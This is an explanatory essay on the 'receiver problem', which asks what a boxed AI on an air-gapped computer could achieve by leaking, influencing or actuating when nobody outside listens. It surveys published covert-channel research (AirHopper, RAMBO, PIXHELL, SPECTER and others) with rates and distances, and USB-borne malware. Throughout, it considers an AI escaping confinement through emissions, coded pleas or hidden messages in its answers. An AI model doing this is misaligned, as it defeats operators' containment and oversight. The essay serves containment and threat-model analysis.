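# The receiver problem: what an air-gapped AI can do when nobody outside is listening

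## What is the receiver problem, and how do leaking, influencing and actuating differ?

An air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless link to any outside network. Organisations isolate computers in this way when the data on them is too sensitive to expose to the Internet, or when a breach could be dangerous, and the practice is common in military networks, stock exchanges and industrial control systems. An isolated computer still gives off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and since the 1990s researchers have published many ways that software could vary those emissions to send data out. Nearly all of that work assumes that somebody has arranged for a device nearby to pick up the signal. The receiver problem is the question of what these methods can achieve when the sender is an artificial intelligence on such a computer and nobody outside is listening for its signal.

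*AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this assumption. The researchers wrote malware that made an isolated desktop computer emit a signal in the FM radio band, and a mobile phone a few metres away picked it up. They had installed software on the phone that used its built-in FM radio to receive the signal and turn it back into data, which an attacker could then collect over the Internet or by text message. In the attack they envisioned, the phone belongs to an employee who carries it to work every day and need not have any malicious intent.

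Without the phone, the malware runs exactly as before and the computer emits the same signal, but the attack now produces only faint radio noise. The malware cannot detect the difference because it never received anything back from the phone. The signal weakens as it spreads and ends up as a minute amount of heat in the walls and furniture.

### Air gaps and boxed AIs

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data moves only by hand, under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk from one computer to another. An air gap therefore rules out automatic links to other systems, but it does not imply shielding against emissions, and the isolated computer can still run the equipment it already runs, such as a screen, a fan or a pump.

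A boxed AI runs on an isolated computer whose only intended contact with the world is a restricted input and output. In the simplest arrangement, people type questions into the machine and read the answers from its screen. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a closely related problem in computer security. He asked how a customer could run somebody else's program so that it could transmit information only to the program that called it. He was concerned that the program would leak, meaning that it would transmit the customer's data to the program's owner. His simplest remedy was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. He rejected this as impractical because it would forbid even routine requests to the operating system. A boxed AI comes closer to total isolation because the box encloses the operating system and the hardware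 along with the program.

One large difference, though, is that Lampson's service has an owner, and every leak on his list ends with the owner, or a program working for the owner, collecting the data. For example, the service writes the data to a file in the owner's directory for the owner to read later, or encodes it in its bill, of which the owner must get a copy. The service was worth confining because its owner wanted the data, so Lampson had no reason to ask what it could achieve if nobody collected the data, which is the question to ask about a boxed AI.

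### Covert channels and side channels

Lampson's note also gave the covert channel its name. He reserved the term for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on system load. If a service varies how heavily it loads the machine, a second program running at the same time can read data from the changes in performance. Millen points out in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the term has since widened to include hidden uses of shared storage, which Lampson had put in a separate category.

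Later definitions make the second party explicit. Shirey describes a covert channel as one that enables "two cooperating entities" to transfer information in violation of a system's security policy, and adds that the two may both be insiders or may be an insider and an outsider. The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, repeats the definition word for word. Millen explains that, in practice, the hostile program has to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period while a cooperating receiver program is running. On these definitions, a sender with no partner has no covert channel.

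An example in Lampson's note, which he credits to A.G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, shows how much a sender can depend on the receiver. Two programs pass bits between them by opening and closing shared files. The sender sets a bit and signals that it is ready, then the receiver reads the bit and signals back. The sender waits for that reply before moving on, so without a receiver it would set the first bit and wait forever.

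Air-gap channels usually carry no reply. *BitWhisper* (2015), which used heat to pass data between neighbouring computers, describes the earlier channels it reviews, including AirHopper, as one-way, with no path back into the isolated network. A lone sender on such a channel would transmit its whole message and never find out that nobody had received it. Engineers call acting without observing the results open-loop action, and a sender behind an air gap normally operates this way.

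Lampson also wrote, about another example he credited to Fraser, that suitable encoding can get information through a noisy channel reliably however small the program's effect on the system, as long as the effect is not zero. The encoding works because the receiver knows it and observes for long enough to separate the data from the noise. Better encoding can make up for a weak signal but not for the lack of a receiver, so not every emission is a leak.

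In a side channel, a receiver deliberately collects information that nobody meant to send. In 1943 an engineer at the Bell Telephone Company noticed spikes on an oscilloscope that revealed the decrypted text of an encrypting teletype. Nobody had designed the teletype to send anything to the oscilloscope. Similarly, in modern side-channel attacks, an observer measures a computer's timing, power consumption or radio emissions and infers a secret key from them.

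A boxed AI with no accomplice would be a willing sender without a willing observer, the reverse of the teletype case. Research on covert channels assumes two interested parties, and research on side channels assumes an interested observer, so results from either field apply to the lone AI only after somebody explains where the observer comes from.

### The usual threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who an attacker is, what they want and what they can do. In air-gap research, the attacker is typically a person or organisation outside the isolated network who wants the data on it. Guri and colleagues break the attack into four steps, only the first of which concerns the isolated computer. The attacker gets hostile code onto that computer, infects mobile phones that may come near it, sets up a channel for commanding those phones, and has a phone detect the signal and pass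 the data back.

In newer work, the same attacker still arranges both the transmitter and the receiver, but the hardware differs. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) gives the attacker an ordinary antenna and a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio whose tuning and decoding happen in software. *COVID-bit* (2022) describes a "bifurcated" attack, in which a transmitter and a receiver communicate covertly, and presents a receiver that works with any ordinary smartphone. Other researchers have used a neighbouring computer with an Internet connection, or a camera with a view of the machine, as the receiver.

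There are four roles outside the box, and one device or person can fill more than one of them. The receiver is the device that detects a signal and turns it back into data. A relay passes received data on without using it. The addressee is the person or program that finally reads the data and acts on it. An accomplice is any person, program or other AI outside the box that helps the boxed AI, either knowingly or because somebody set it up to help. In AirHopper, the phone is both receiver and relay, and the attacker is the addressee. The hostile program on the phone fills the accomplice's role, since the attacker put it there to help. The employee who carries the phone is not an accomplice, because they don't know about the signal and nobody told them to help with it.

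The table sets out what the attacker provides in AirHopper and what an AI acting alone would have in its place.

| Part of the attack | Who provides it in AirHopper | An AI acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| A sender inside | The attacker, by infecting the isolated computer | Present from the start |
| A receiver in range | The attacker, by infecting the phones of people who work nearby | Absent |
| A shared code | The authors of the malware, who write both halves | The AI can choose a code, but nobody outside knows it |
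| A decision about when to listen | The attacker, by a schedule, by the phone's location or by remote command | Absent |
| A relay | The phone, which stores the data until it has a connection | Absent |
| An addressee | The attacker, who wants the data | Absent |

The AI is better off than the human attacker only in the first row. Guri and colleagues write that real attacks had already shown that isolated networks can be breached, and they cite Stuxnet, the worm that reached an Iranian nuclear plant on removable media. They describe getting the data out as one of the hardest remaining phases of such an attack. The AI is already inside the network, but it lacks everything that made it possible for human attackers to get data out.

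The first row needs a qualification, because malware controls what the computer does from moment to moment, whereas an AI that can only print answers may have no control over the machine it runs on. If the AI can run its own programs, it may not need high privileges, since *COVID-bit* reports that its technique works from ordinary user programs. Assuming the AI can do this is a reasonable simplification, because the gaps in the other rows remain whatever it can do on the machine.

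The lack of a receiver matters because data is valuable only to somebody who can use it. Millen asks how long a 512-bit encryption key will stay secret if it leaks at one bit per second. The answer is under nine minutes, which is why defenders worry about even very slow channels. But the key is valuable to an attacker who has the encrypted files or expects to get them. An AI with nobody outside has no one to use the key on its behalf. Other things an AI might conceivably want to send also need a receiver. A request for help needs a reader who understands it and is inclined to respond, and a copy of the AI's code needs a computer that will store and run it.

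Some of the entries marked absent could be wrong for a particular building. Offices contain microphones, cameras and radios, installed for other purposes, that could pick up a signal, and a curious engineer might notice something odd. These possibilities need separate evidence, which AirHopper doesn't provide because the experimenters set up the receiver themselves.

### Leaking, direct influence and actuation

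A computer that can send a radio signal can't necessarily act on the world, though the two abilities are easily confused. Leaking information, influencing and actuating are three different abilities, and each requires something different outside the box.

Leaking means making information from inside the box available outside it, as in the AirHopper example. The sender's part is to emit a signal. For the leak to have any consequence, a receiver must also be in range, and the intended recipient must read the result and act on it.

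Direct influence means changing something outside the box through physical effects that nobody has to decode. It only requires something nearby that is physically susceptible to those effects. For example, a computer under heavy load gives off heat, which may warm a second computer beside it enough to make its fan run faster. *BitWhisper* instead used heat as a covert channel with a cooperating receiver, in which software on the neighbouring computer read the temperature changes as data.

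Actuation means operating a physical device that the computer can control. For example, electronic lawn sprinkler controllers traditionally had no network connection, but an AI running on one could still open the valves. The valves respond because someone wired them to the controller for that purpose, so actuation requires a device that is already connected. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because a wire to a valve is not a link to an outside network.

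Leaking and direct influence differ largely in where the energy comes from. A receiver has its own power supply, so the signal only has to be strong enough to detect. The phone's battery and the mobile network then supply the energy to pass it on. When nobody decodes the signal, any effect usually has to be produced by the energy that arrives. The neighbour's fan is a partial exception, because it runs on the neighbour's electricity and a little warmth can trigger a larger response, but it can only respond in the way its designers provided for.

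A successful demonstration of leaking is therefore weak evidence about direct influence. Guri and colleagues measured how much data they could recover and from how far away, which does not settle whether the same computer could disturb, say, a medical device in the next room. Testing that would require measuring what the emission changes in an object that is not built or programmed to detect it.

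A single act can also fall under two of these headings. An AI that switches a connected scanner's lamp on and off is actuating, whether or not anyone is watching. If a camera across the street records the flashes and somebody decodes them, the AI has leaked information as well. Leaking and actuating need different precautions. Banning phones from the room removes possible receivers, but the AI can still operate the sprinkler valves until they are disconnected. Disconnecting them does nothing about radio emissions.

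Of the three, leaking could have the largest consequences, since an addressee might be a person with money and an Internet connection. But that person would be the one acting, so what the AI could achieve would depend on their willingness to act.

### The permitted output

A boxed AI's permitted answers are one route out of the box with no receiver problem, because they have a human reader by design. The AI might use them to persuade that reader of something, or might hide a message in them for somebody else to find. Lampson classed such routes as legitimate channels. His example was the bill for a service, and he thought that suitably restricting the bill's form would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though cutting it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. Millen calls hiding messages in permitted communication "information hiding", and distinguishes it from covert channels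 because the two parties are allowed to communicate and only the content is restricted.

The question here concerns only unintended physical routes out of the machine, which are the computer's emissions and the equipment it can command. The AI's permitted answers may well be the more dangerous way out, but whether they are safe depends on who reads them and what those readers may do next, which is a separate subject from the physics of the machine.

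Here, "air gap" refers only to the lack of a network link. NIST's *logical perimeter* entry notes that people commonly use the term for the place where a human reviews a system's output before it goes further. In that sense, the person reading a boxed AI's answers would be the air gap.

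## What must happen at the far end before a signal becomes a message?

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) divides a communication system into five parts. A source chooses a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and a channel carries it. At the far end, a receiver turns the signal back into the message and passes it to a destination, "the person (or thing) for whom the message is intended". A boxed AI that can run its own programs could act as both source and transmitter, with the surrounding air as the channel, but the receiver and destination have to come from outside.

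### The steps of reception

The receiving end needs a sensor that responds to the right physical quantity. An ordinary camera will not record a radio signal, and a radio tuned to one band picks up little from another. If the sensor does not capture the signal, later processing cannot recover it.

The device must then detect the signal. A sensor's output always contains noise, random fluctuations from its own electronics and other nearby sources, so the device has to decide whether a signal is also present. It usually does this by comparing a measurement with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the device miss more weak signals. A missed signal stays in the record as ordinary background, and nobody has a reason to examine it.

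The receiver also has to synchronise with the sender, which means working out where each symbol and each message begins. One of Shannon's example codes writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, so DAB becomes 111010. A receiver that misses the first digit gets 11010 and decodes it as CB, with no sign of an error.

A receiver can decode a signal only if it already has the code. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) gives an example in which the only two possible messages are the text of the King James Bible and the word "yes". The transmitter could send 0 for the Bible and 1 for "yes". A single digit then conveys the whole Bible, but only to someone who knows what the digit stands for and already has the text.

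Something must also store the message or pass it on until the addressee can read it. In AirHopper, the phone did both. A device that records the raw signal is especially useful, because somebody could find and decode the signal years later. Without a recording, working out the code afterwards doesn't help, because no usable signal remains.

The last step is for the addressee to read the message and act on it. A decoded message has almost no effect if it stays in a log file that nobody opens.

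*Communication Amid Uncertainty* distinguishes "centrally-designed" communication systems from "self-designed" ones, such as human communication. An attacker who sets up both ends of an air-gap channel has a centrally designed system. An AI acting alone would need somebody to build the receiving end without instructions.

### Mutual information and the particular receiver

Mutual information measures how much an observation reveals about what the sender emitted. Let X be the emission and Y what a particular receiver observes. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, before the observation, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

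I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Shannon illustrates this with a source that sends 1,000 random binary digits a second over a channel that flips one digit in every hundred. The recipient gets 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because they don't know which digits are wrong. If the noise is so strong that the received digits don't depend on the transmitted ones, about half will still be right, as they would be if the recipient tossed a coin for each one, but the mutual information is zero.

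Because Y is what a particular receiver observes, the amount of information a computer gives away depends on the receiver. The walls that absorb a radio signal warm very slightly, so their exact physical state depends on X, and the mutual information between X and that state could in principle be large. But nobody observes the exact state of a wall. A wall thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree would show no change, so its mutual information with X would be practically zero. If there is no receiver, Y is in effect a constant and gives no information about X, even though the room still holds traces of X.

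A relay cannot make up for a poor observation. If it turns its observation Y into an output Z and has no other access to X, then I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y), a result called the data-processing inequality. Forwarding a useless recording from a phone to a powerful data centre therefore does not improve the recording.

A receiver can observe an emission perfectly and still learn nothing about the message. Suppose a sender answers yes or no by turning a light on or off, and tosses a coin to decide which state means yes. A camera pointed at the light obtains one bit about the emission, but a viewer who doesn't know how the coin fell learns nothing about the answer, because "on" is equally likely to mean yes or no. If M is the message, K is the convention and Y is the camera's observation, then I(M;Y) = 0 but I(M;Y|K) = 1 bit.

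A stranger has a better chance of decoding a longer message. If the sender kept to one convention for a whole page of English, the viewer could try both conventions and keep the version that reads as English. The viewer is missing at most one bit of information about which convention was used, however long the page is. So a stranger can sometimes recover a code from the message itself, if the number of candidate codes is manageable and somebody has a reason to try them.

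### How much a weak signal can carry

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate of mutual information that any choice of source can achieve over it. For a channel with Gaussian noise (random noise that follows a bell curve) spread evenly across its frequencies, the capacity is:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth in hertz, which is the width of the frequency range in use. S is the average power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise in the same frequency range. The logarithm is to base 2 because capacity is measured in bits.

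With a bandwidth of 125 kHz and a signal 100 times weaker than the noise, S/N is 0.01, log₂(1.01) is about 0.0144, and the capacity is about 1,800 bits per second. In free space, power falls with the square of distance, so a receiver four times as far away gets a signal 16 times weaker, a drop of about 12 decibels. The capacity falls to about 113 bits per second.

The capacity also falls by a factor of almost 16 because, for very weak signals, it is nearly proportional to signal power. Spreading the same power over a wider band adds almost no capacity, since the wider band lets in proportionally more noise.

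Capacity is the limit for the best possible code with a receiver that knows the code, and at these signal levels knowing the code makes a very large difference. So although the formula gives a capacity above zero whenever any signal arrives, this doesn't mean that every computer is leaking at every distance.

A receiver that knows the waveform can use a matched filter, which multiplies the incoming samples by the expected waveform and adds up the results. If the waveform is present, the signal's contributions all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of samples. The noise is as often positive as negative, so its sum grows only with the square root of that number. In the example, the signal's amplitude is a tenth of the noise's, and a bandwidth of 125 kHz provides 250,000 independent samples per second. After 10,000 samples, or 0.04 seconds, the signal has contributed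 1,000 units and the noise typically about 100. At four times the distance, reaching the same tenfold margin takes 16 times as long, or 0.64 seconds.

If the receiver uses the wrong waveform, the signal's contributions mostly cancel too. If the waveform is a sequence of 10,000 positive or negative steps, there are 2^10,000 possibilities, far too many to test one by one. The receiver also needs the correct starting point, but it can find that by trying successive offsets.

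A listener who doesn't know the waveform can look for a signal by measuring the total energy instead. *Data-Driven Spectrum Access Technologies for 6G* (Sohrabi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an energy detector for mobile-phone base stations that need to know whether a satellite is using a frequency. The detector averages the energy it receives over a period and reports a signal if the average exceeds a threshold.

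In the example above, the signal would raise the total power by 1%. A few seconds of averaging would smooth out the random fluctuations enough to reveal that rise, but only if the listener knew the normal noise level to better than 1%. That is unlikely in an office, where equipment switches on and off all day. If the listener's estimate of the background could be off by more than 1%, longer averaging gives a more precise total but doesn't show whether the extra energy is a signal. Engineers call this kind of limit a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) wall. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (2016) defines it as the ratio below which no number of samples can bring the rates of false alarms and missed signals both down to one half or less, where one half is what random guessing would achieve. Even when an energy detector succeeds, it shows only that something is transmitting.

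Knowing a signal's waveform in advance makes the signal much easier to detect and read. GPS signals are weaker than the background noise when they reach the ground, yet cheap receivers can use them because their manufacturers already know the waveforms. An equally weak signal with an unknown waveform would be very hard to find, let alone read.

### Sending without a reply

GPS satellites also get no acknowledgement from the phones and cars that use them, so one-way communication can work. In fact, for a channel whose noise affects each symbol independently, a return path does not raise the capacity. GPS does have a published signal format, and people have built a very large number of receivers to fit it.

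A sender in a box has neither, and without replies it can't find out what it lacks. It has to choose a data rate without knowing how far away a listener might be. If it sent 1,000 bits per second in the earlier example, a nearby receiver could recover all of it, since the capacity there is about 1,800. At four times the distance the capacity is only 113, and Shannon's proof means that at least 887 bits per second of uncertainty would remain, whatever code the sender used. Sending at 100 bits per second would suit both receivers but leave most of the nearer one's capacity unused. With a return path, the sender could try a rate and adjust it.

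The receiver also cannot ask for a repeat. Shannon considered an observer who sees both the transmitted and the received digits and sends corrections to the receiver over a second channel. In his example, where one digit in a hundred is received incorrectly, 81 bits per second of correction data would be enough to repair almost all of the errors. Across an air gap, nobody can compare the two versions.

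The sender can build in redundancy instead. If it sends each digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, an error rate of one in 100 falls to about one in 3,400, but transmission is only a third as fast. Better codes exist, and Shannon proved that at any rate below the channel's capacity, some code makes errors as rare as desired without slowing the transmission further. The best codes work on long blocks of data, which causes long delays at both ends. Repeating the whole message also helps a receiver that was off during the first transmission.

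Redundancy cannot make up for a missing step in receiving a message. If noise flips half of the digits at random, a majority vote over three copies is still wrong half of the time. Redundancy also doesn't help a receiver who doesn't know the code, because that isn't a transmission error. Adding error correction can make the code harder to work out, since the extra digits follow rules that the receiver would also have to discover.

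Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, study what two parties can do when they have not agreed on a language. In one example, a computer must print an image but doesn't know which format the printer uses. It can try every format and check what comes out. They prove that this approach works in general if two conditions hold. The other party must be helpful, meaning that some user could achieve the goal with it, and the user must be able to sense whether it is making progress. They also prove that such a universal strategy requires sensing when the goal must be achieved in a finite exchange, but this proof does not extend to interactions that go on forever.

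A lone sender could send its message in 50 different codes in turn. This would take about 50 times as long and would reach a patient listener who happened to know one of the codes, but the sender could not tell which code had worked, or whether any had.

A boxed AI has one incoming path, its permitted input. If an operator typed a question about the odd noise coming from the machine, the AI would learn that somebody had noticed. Operators could avoid this accidental acknowledgement by not discussing the machine's emissions with the AI.

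### Agreeing on a code without contact

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that people can sometimes coordinate without communicating. In his best-known example, two people have to find each other in New York City without having arranged a time or place. Each can guess what the other will guess, so noon at a famous landmark is a good choice. Such obvious choices are called focal points or Schelling points. Wright (2020) recounts in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* that an American television programme staged the game in 2006, and the players found each other within hours, on the observation deck of the Empire State Building and in Times Square.

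Astronomers use focal points in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because they have to guess where an unknown sender would expect them to look. Schelling cited an early proposal to listen at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, which hydrogen emits throughout the universe. A focal point can also be a time. *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* (2026) proposes using conspicuous astronomical bursts as shared markers, so that both sides can independently work out when and where to signal.

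Wright's own proposal shows how hard it is to find a unique answer. The physicist Max Planck devised a set of units from constants of nature and believed that they would keep their meaning for non-human cultures. Wright multiplied the Planck energy by successive powers of the fine-structure constant (about 1/137) to get a series of frequencies that a sender might choose, including about 191 MHz and 26.2 GHz. But he points out that a physicist who left out a factor of 2π, or started from the charge of a quark instead of an electron, would get a different series. Two parties could therefore both reason well and still tune to different frequencies.

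A boxed AI and the people around it have much more in common than two civilisations do. An AI trained on human writing would know Morse code, the standard computer codes for letters, and the hours that people treat as significant. Somebody who recorded a slow on-off signal in Morse code could probably read it. Another copy of the same AI would share even more with the sender.

A focal point needs shared knowledge, and *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026) adds that each party must also be aware of what the other knows. In the New York game, both players know that somebody is looking for them. *Mutual detectability* (2020) argues similarly that the prospects for contact improve when each side has evidence that the other exists. The operators of a boxed AI know that it exists, but they may have no evidence that it is signalling through its emissions, and people in the next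 office may not know the AI exists. Nobody chooses a frequency to monitor for a message they don't expect. The exception is security staff who check for suspicious emissions, and they are probably the people least likely to help the AI.

More efficient signals are also harder for a stranger to notice. As a code approaches the capacity of a channel, its signal looks more like random noise, which a stranger is most likely to ignore. A steady tone is much easier to find, because engineers routinely look for tones, but it conveys little beyond the fact that something is transmitting. A message for strangers would have to be simple and repetitive, and therefore slow, and it would need more power than one for a prepared receiver. As Wright notes, a search is more sensitive at one chosen frequency than across many, because searching more frequencies produces more false alarms.

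Someone who notices a pattern still has to understand it and then act on it. Shannon and Weaver separate these problems into levels: how accurately the symbols arrive, how well they convey the intended meaning, and whether the meaning affects the recipient's conduct in the desired way. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A technician might notice that a computer is emitting a regular pulse, conclude that a power supply is failing, and replace it. The technician has detected the signal correctly and acted on it, but has received no message.

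It is difficult for one side alone to ensure understanding. Weaver, who wrote the part of the book that sets out these levels, observes that if one person doubts whether another has understood, more talking can never completely settle the matter. Even a "yes" might come from somebody who misunderstood the question. People make this difficulty tolerable by building on words whose meaning they have already established in practice, such as by pointing at things and watching each other's reactions. A sender that receives nothing back cannot do this.

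A technician who did decode a plea for help might report it to the operators, who could switch the machine off or move it to a shielded room that signals would have more trouble getting out of.

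## What listeners did the demonstrated air-gap channels use, and how much could they carry?

The researchers who demonstrated air-gap channels supplied their own receivers. Most were everyday devices loaded with special software, and most of the others were radios that somebody would have to bring to the building. Very few receivers needed neither special software nor someone to bring them.

An air-gap channel usually reaches furthest at its lowest data rate, so a summary that pairs its longest published distance with its highest published rate may describe a combination that was never tested.

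### Receivers that somebody has to infect

In Guri and colleagues' AirHopper, an infected phone received 13 to 60 bytes per second (104 to 480 bits) at distances of 1 to 7 metres.

Their next radio channel, GSMem (2015), used cellular frequencies, so the receiver could be a basic mobile phone of the kind some secure sites still allow. The researchers had to alter the firmware of the phone's baseband chip, the processor that runs the cellular radio, because the standard firmware processes only phone network transmissions. The altered phone received one or two bits per second, and its maximum range was 5.5 metres. A dedicated radio receiver picked up the signal from more than 30 metres away.

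Guri (2020), in *AIR-FI*, met the same obstacle with Wi-Fi. The isolated computer has no Wi-Fi hardware and doesn't produce Wi-Fi packets, so a normal laptop nearby would register its signal only as interference. To read the signal, a program needs the raw measurements a Wi-Fi chip makes before it tries to decode packets. An attacker would usually have to compromise the receiving device's driver or firmware to get them. Guri's experiments used a USB Wi-Fi adapter whose chip can report these measurements.

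AIR-FI tested four computers, and the results varied. The Wi-Fi adapter received 1 bit per second from one computer at distances of up to 8 metres, with almost no errors. From another, it received 16 bits per second at up to 3 metres, but between 4% and 15% of the bits were wrong. The top rate of 100 bits per second came from a software-defined radio, which also worked at 8 metres. A table that lists AIR-FI as a channel to Wi-Fi devices at 100 bits per second over 8 metres therefore wrongly attributes the radio's result to the adapter.

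BitWhisper needed an infected computer beside the isolated one, and the two were at most 40 centimetres apart. It carried one to eight bits per hour, by far the slowest rate of these channels. But heat can pass in both directions, so the two computers could exchange what the researchers called thermal pings. A reply would show the sender that something was receiving, because a neighbouring computer without the program would not respond.

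Several other channels use sound. Organisations sometimes ban loudspeakers from their isolated computers to prevent ultrasonic leaks, so Guri (2024), in *PIXHELL Attack*, used the faint noise that LCD screens make. The receiver was a phone or laptop with an app that listened through the microphone. Guri tested rates of 5, 10 and 20 bits per second and gives the working distance as 2 metres. At that distance and 20 bits per second, the signal-to-noise ratio was between 13 and 27 decibels, depending on the screen, but he does not report how many bits were wrong.

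The PIXHELL signal normally also puts a visible pattern on the screen. Guri suggests sending at night, or dimming the pattern until the screen looks black from a distance. Dimming weakens the sound considerably, and someone looking closely could still notice the pattern.

In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) used a smartwatch to receive ultrasound from ordinary computer speakers. In the proposed attack, an employee wears an infected watch while working at the isolated computer. The paper's conclusion mentions distances of more than 6 metres and rates of up to 50 bits per second. In the laptop test at 50 bits per second, however, 12.5% of the bits were wrong at 6 metres, and the watch recovered nothing at 8 metres. At 5 bits per second, the watch made no errors at any distance up to 9 metres.

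These results are less precise than they look. At 50 bits per second, the watch recovered nothing at 8 metres but made no errors at 9, which suggests that reflections or chance played a large part. Every error rate in the paper's laptop tests is also close to a multiple of 4.2%, or one wrong bit in 24, so each figure may rest on a message of only about 24 bits. Even a channel that got one bit in ten wrong would deliver a message that short without errors about 8% of the time.

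SmartAttack also shows why PIXHELL's signal-to-noise ratios aren't enough to establish how well that channel works. The laptop test with 12.5% errors had a ratio of 28 decibels, higher than any of the PIXHELL ratios at 2 metres and 20 bits per second. The watch's reception also changed with the angle of the wrist, and Guri estimates that a wearer's torso could weaken the signal by more than 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000.

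A phone app normally has to ask for permission to use the microphone. *GAIROSCOPE* (Guri, 2021) used the gyroscope instead, the sensor that measures how the phone is turning. Certain ultrasonic tones make the sensor vibrate slightly and register false movements, which an app can decode. Each of the three phone models tested responded to different tones. An attacker who targets a particular phone can look up its model, but a sender with no outside contact would have to guess which phones were in the room.

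GAIROSCOPE worked at up to 1 metre at 8 bits per second. At 1.4 bits per second, the best phone received the signal without errors from 8 metres away, but only in a room 2 metres wide, where the sound spread out less. In a wider room, the tests went no further than 2 metres, and two of the three phones had many errors at that distance. The paper's comparison table lists a maximum speed of 8 bits per second and a maximum distance of 8 metres, which come from different tests.

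GAIROSCOPE might not need an infected phone. Guri points out that some phone browsers let web pages read the gyroscope, so an attacker could hide the receiver in a website. The experiments used an installed app, so this version remains a proposal. Somebody would still have to write the receiving code and put it on a website, and the phone's owner would need to have that page open near the computer.

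### Receivers that somebody has to bring

A software-defined radio does not have to be infected, because its owner already controls what it does with the signal. But someone has to buy it, place it nearby and run a decoder written for the channel.

In the RAMBO experiments, Guri connected such a radio to a small computer. At 100 bits per second, it received data from three test computers without errors at every distance up to 7 metres. At 200 bits per second, the limit was about 4.5 metres. At 1,000 bits per second, it was 3 metres, where 2% to 4% of the bits were wrong. At 5,000 bits per second and more, the error rates were mostly above 5%.

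BitJabber (2020) also sends data through radio emissions from a computer's memory hardware and receives it with a software-defined radio. Its developers reported rates of up to 300,000 bits per second.

When researchers tried the same signal with both kinds of receiver, the dedicated equipment did much better. In GSMem, it extended the range from 5.5 metres to over 30. In AIR-FI, the radio received 100 times as many bits per second as the Wi-Fi adapter from the same computer at the same distance. For a boxed AI with no accomplice, the receivers that perform best are also the least likely to be nearby. A phone or Wi-Fi device is quite likely to be there, but it performs worse and still needs the special software.

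### Signals that a person can see

In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) tested a channel that a person could read without equipment. An isolated computer switched its USB devices between two visible states while someone watched. On a Windows laptop, a USB mouse's light went off and on clearly enough to carry 1 bit per second. A webcam and a USB hub each carried 0.25 bits per second.

The results depended heavily on the device. A keyboard gave no usable signal on either test computer. A wireless headset kept playing sound after the computer had disabled its USB dongle. The webcam's light was on only while an application was using the camera. None of the five devices worked on the Ubuntu desktop. The sender also needed administrator privileges, which a boxed AI may well lack.

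A phone charging from the isolated computer could receive data too, at 0.2 or 0.25 bits per second. On an Android phone, an app installed by the attacker read the charging status. On an iPhone, the researchers watched the charging indicator. They also received the signal with a software-defined radio, with its antenna touching the USB cable. They decoded a 6-bit and a 48-bit sequence without errors and did not test the radio at any greater distance.

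The mouse and the iPhone come closest to solving the receiver problem, because anyone in the room can see a light. If each dot lasted one second, a computer could spell HELP in Morse code in 37 seconds. But the researchers who watched these devices already knew the code, and someone who was only trying to use the mouse would probably think it was faulty and replace it.

The table gives the main results. In cells marked "across all tests", the highest rate and the longest distance may come from different tests.

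| Channel | Receiver | What somebody has to do first | Rate and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper (2014) | Phone with FM radio | Install software on the phone | 104–480 bit/s and 1–7 m across all tests |
| GSMem (2015) | Basic mobile phone | Alter its radio firmware | 1–2 bit/s and up to 5.5 m across all tests |
| BitWhisper (2015) | Neighbouring computer | Infect it | 1–8 bits per hour and up to 40 cm across all tests |
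| AIR-FI (2020) | Wi-Fi device | Usually, compromise its driver or firmware | 1 bit/s at 8 m; 16 bit/s at 3 m, with errors |
| AIR-FI (2020) | Software-defined radio | Bring it and run the decoder | 100 bit/s at 8 m |
| BitJabber (2020) | Software-defined radio | Bring it and run the decoder | Up to 300,000 bit/s |
| GAIROSCOPE (2021) | Phone gyroscope | Install an app | 8 bit/s at 1 m; 1.4 bit/s at 8 m in a narrow room |
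| RAMBO (2024) | Software-defined radio | Bring it and run the decoder | 100 bit/s at 7 m; 1,000 bit/s at 3 m, with 2–4% errors |
| PIXHELL (2024) | Phone or laptop microphone | Infect the phone or laptop | 20 bit/s at 2 m, error rate unknown |
| SmartAttack (2025) | Smartwatch | Infect the watch | 5 bit/s at 9 m; 50 bit/s at 6 m, with 12.5% errors |
| SPECTER (2026) | Android phone on charge | Install an app and plug the phone in | 0.2–0.25 bit/s |
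| SPECTER (2026) | Person watching a mouse or iPhone | Tell the person the code | 1 bit/s (mouse); 0.2–0.25 bit/s (iPhone) |

### How attackers have actually crossed air gaps

Attackers have been breaking into isolated networks for many years, and Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz of the security company ESET reviewed the publicly known cases in *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021). Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, puts their count at more than 17 sets of malicious tools, although he cites the same review elsewhere for more than 15 and for more than 25. All the tools in the review used USB media to move data in and out, as Guri notes in the PIXHELL paper.

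USBCulprit, discovered in 2020, is a typical example. It searched an infected computer for documents and presentations, encrypted them and hid them on a USB drive. It could spread to another network when somebody plugged the drive into a computer there. ProjectSauron kept stolen data in hidden partitions on USB devices and went undetected for five years. In 2008, the Agent.btz worm got into classified US military networks after somebody plugged an infected drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East.

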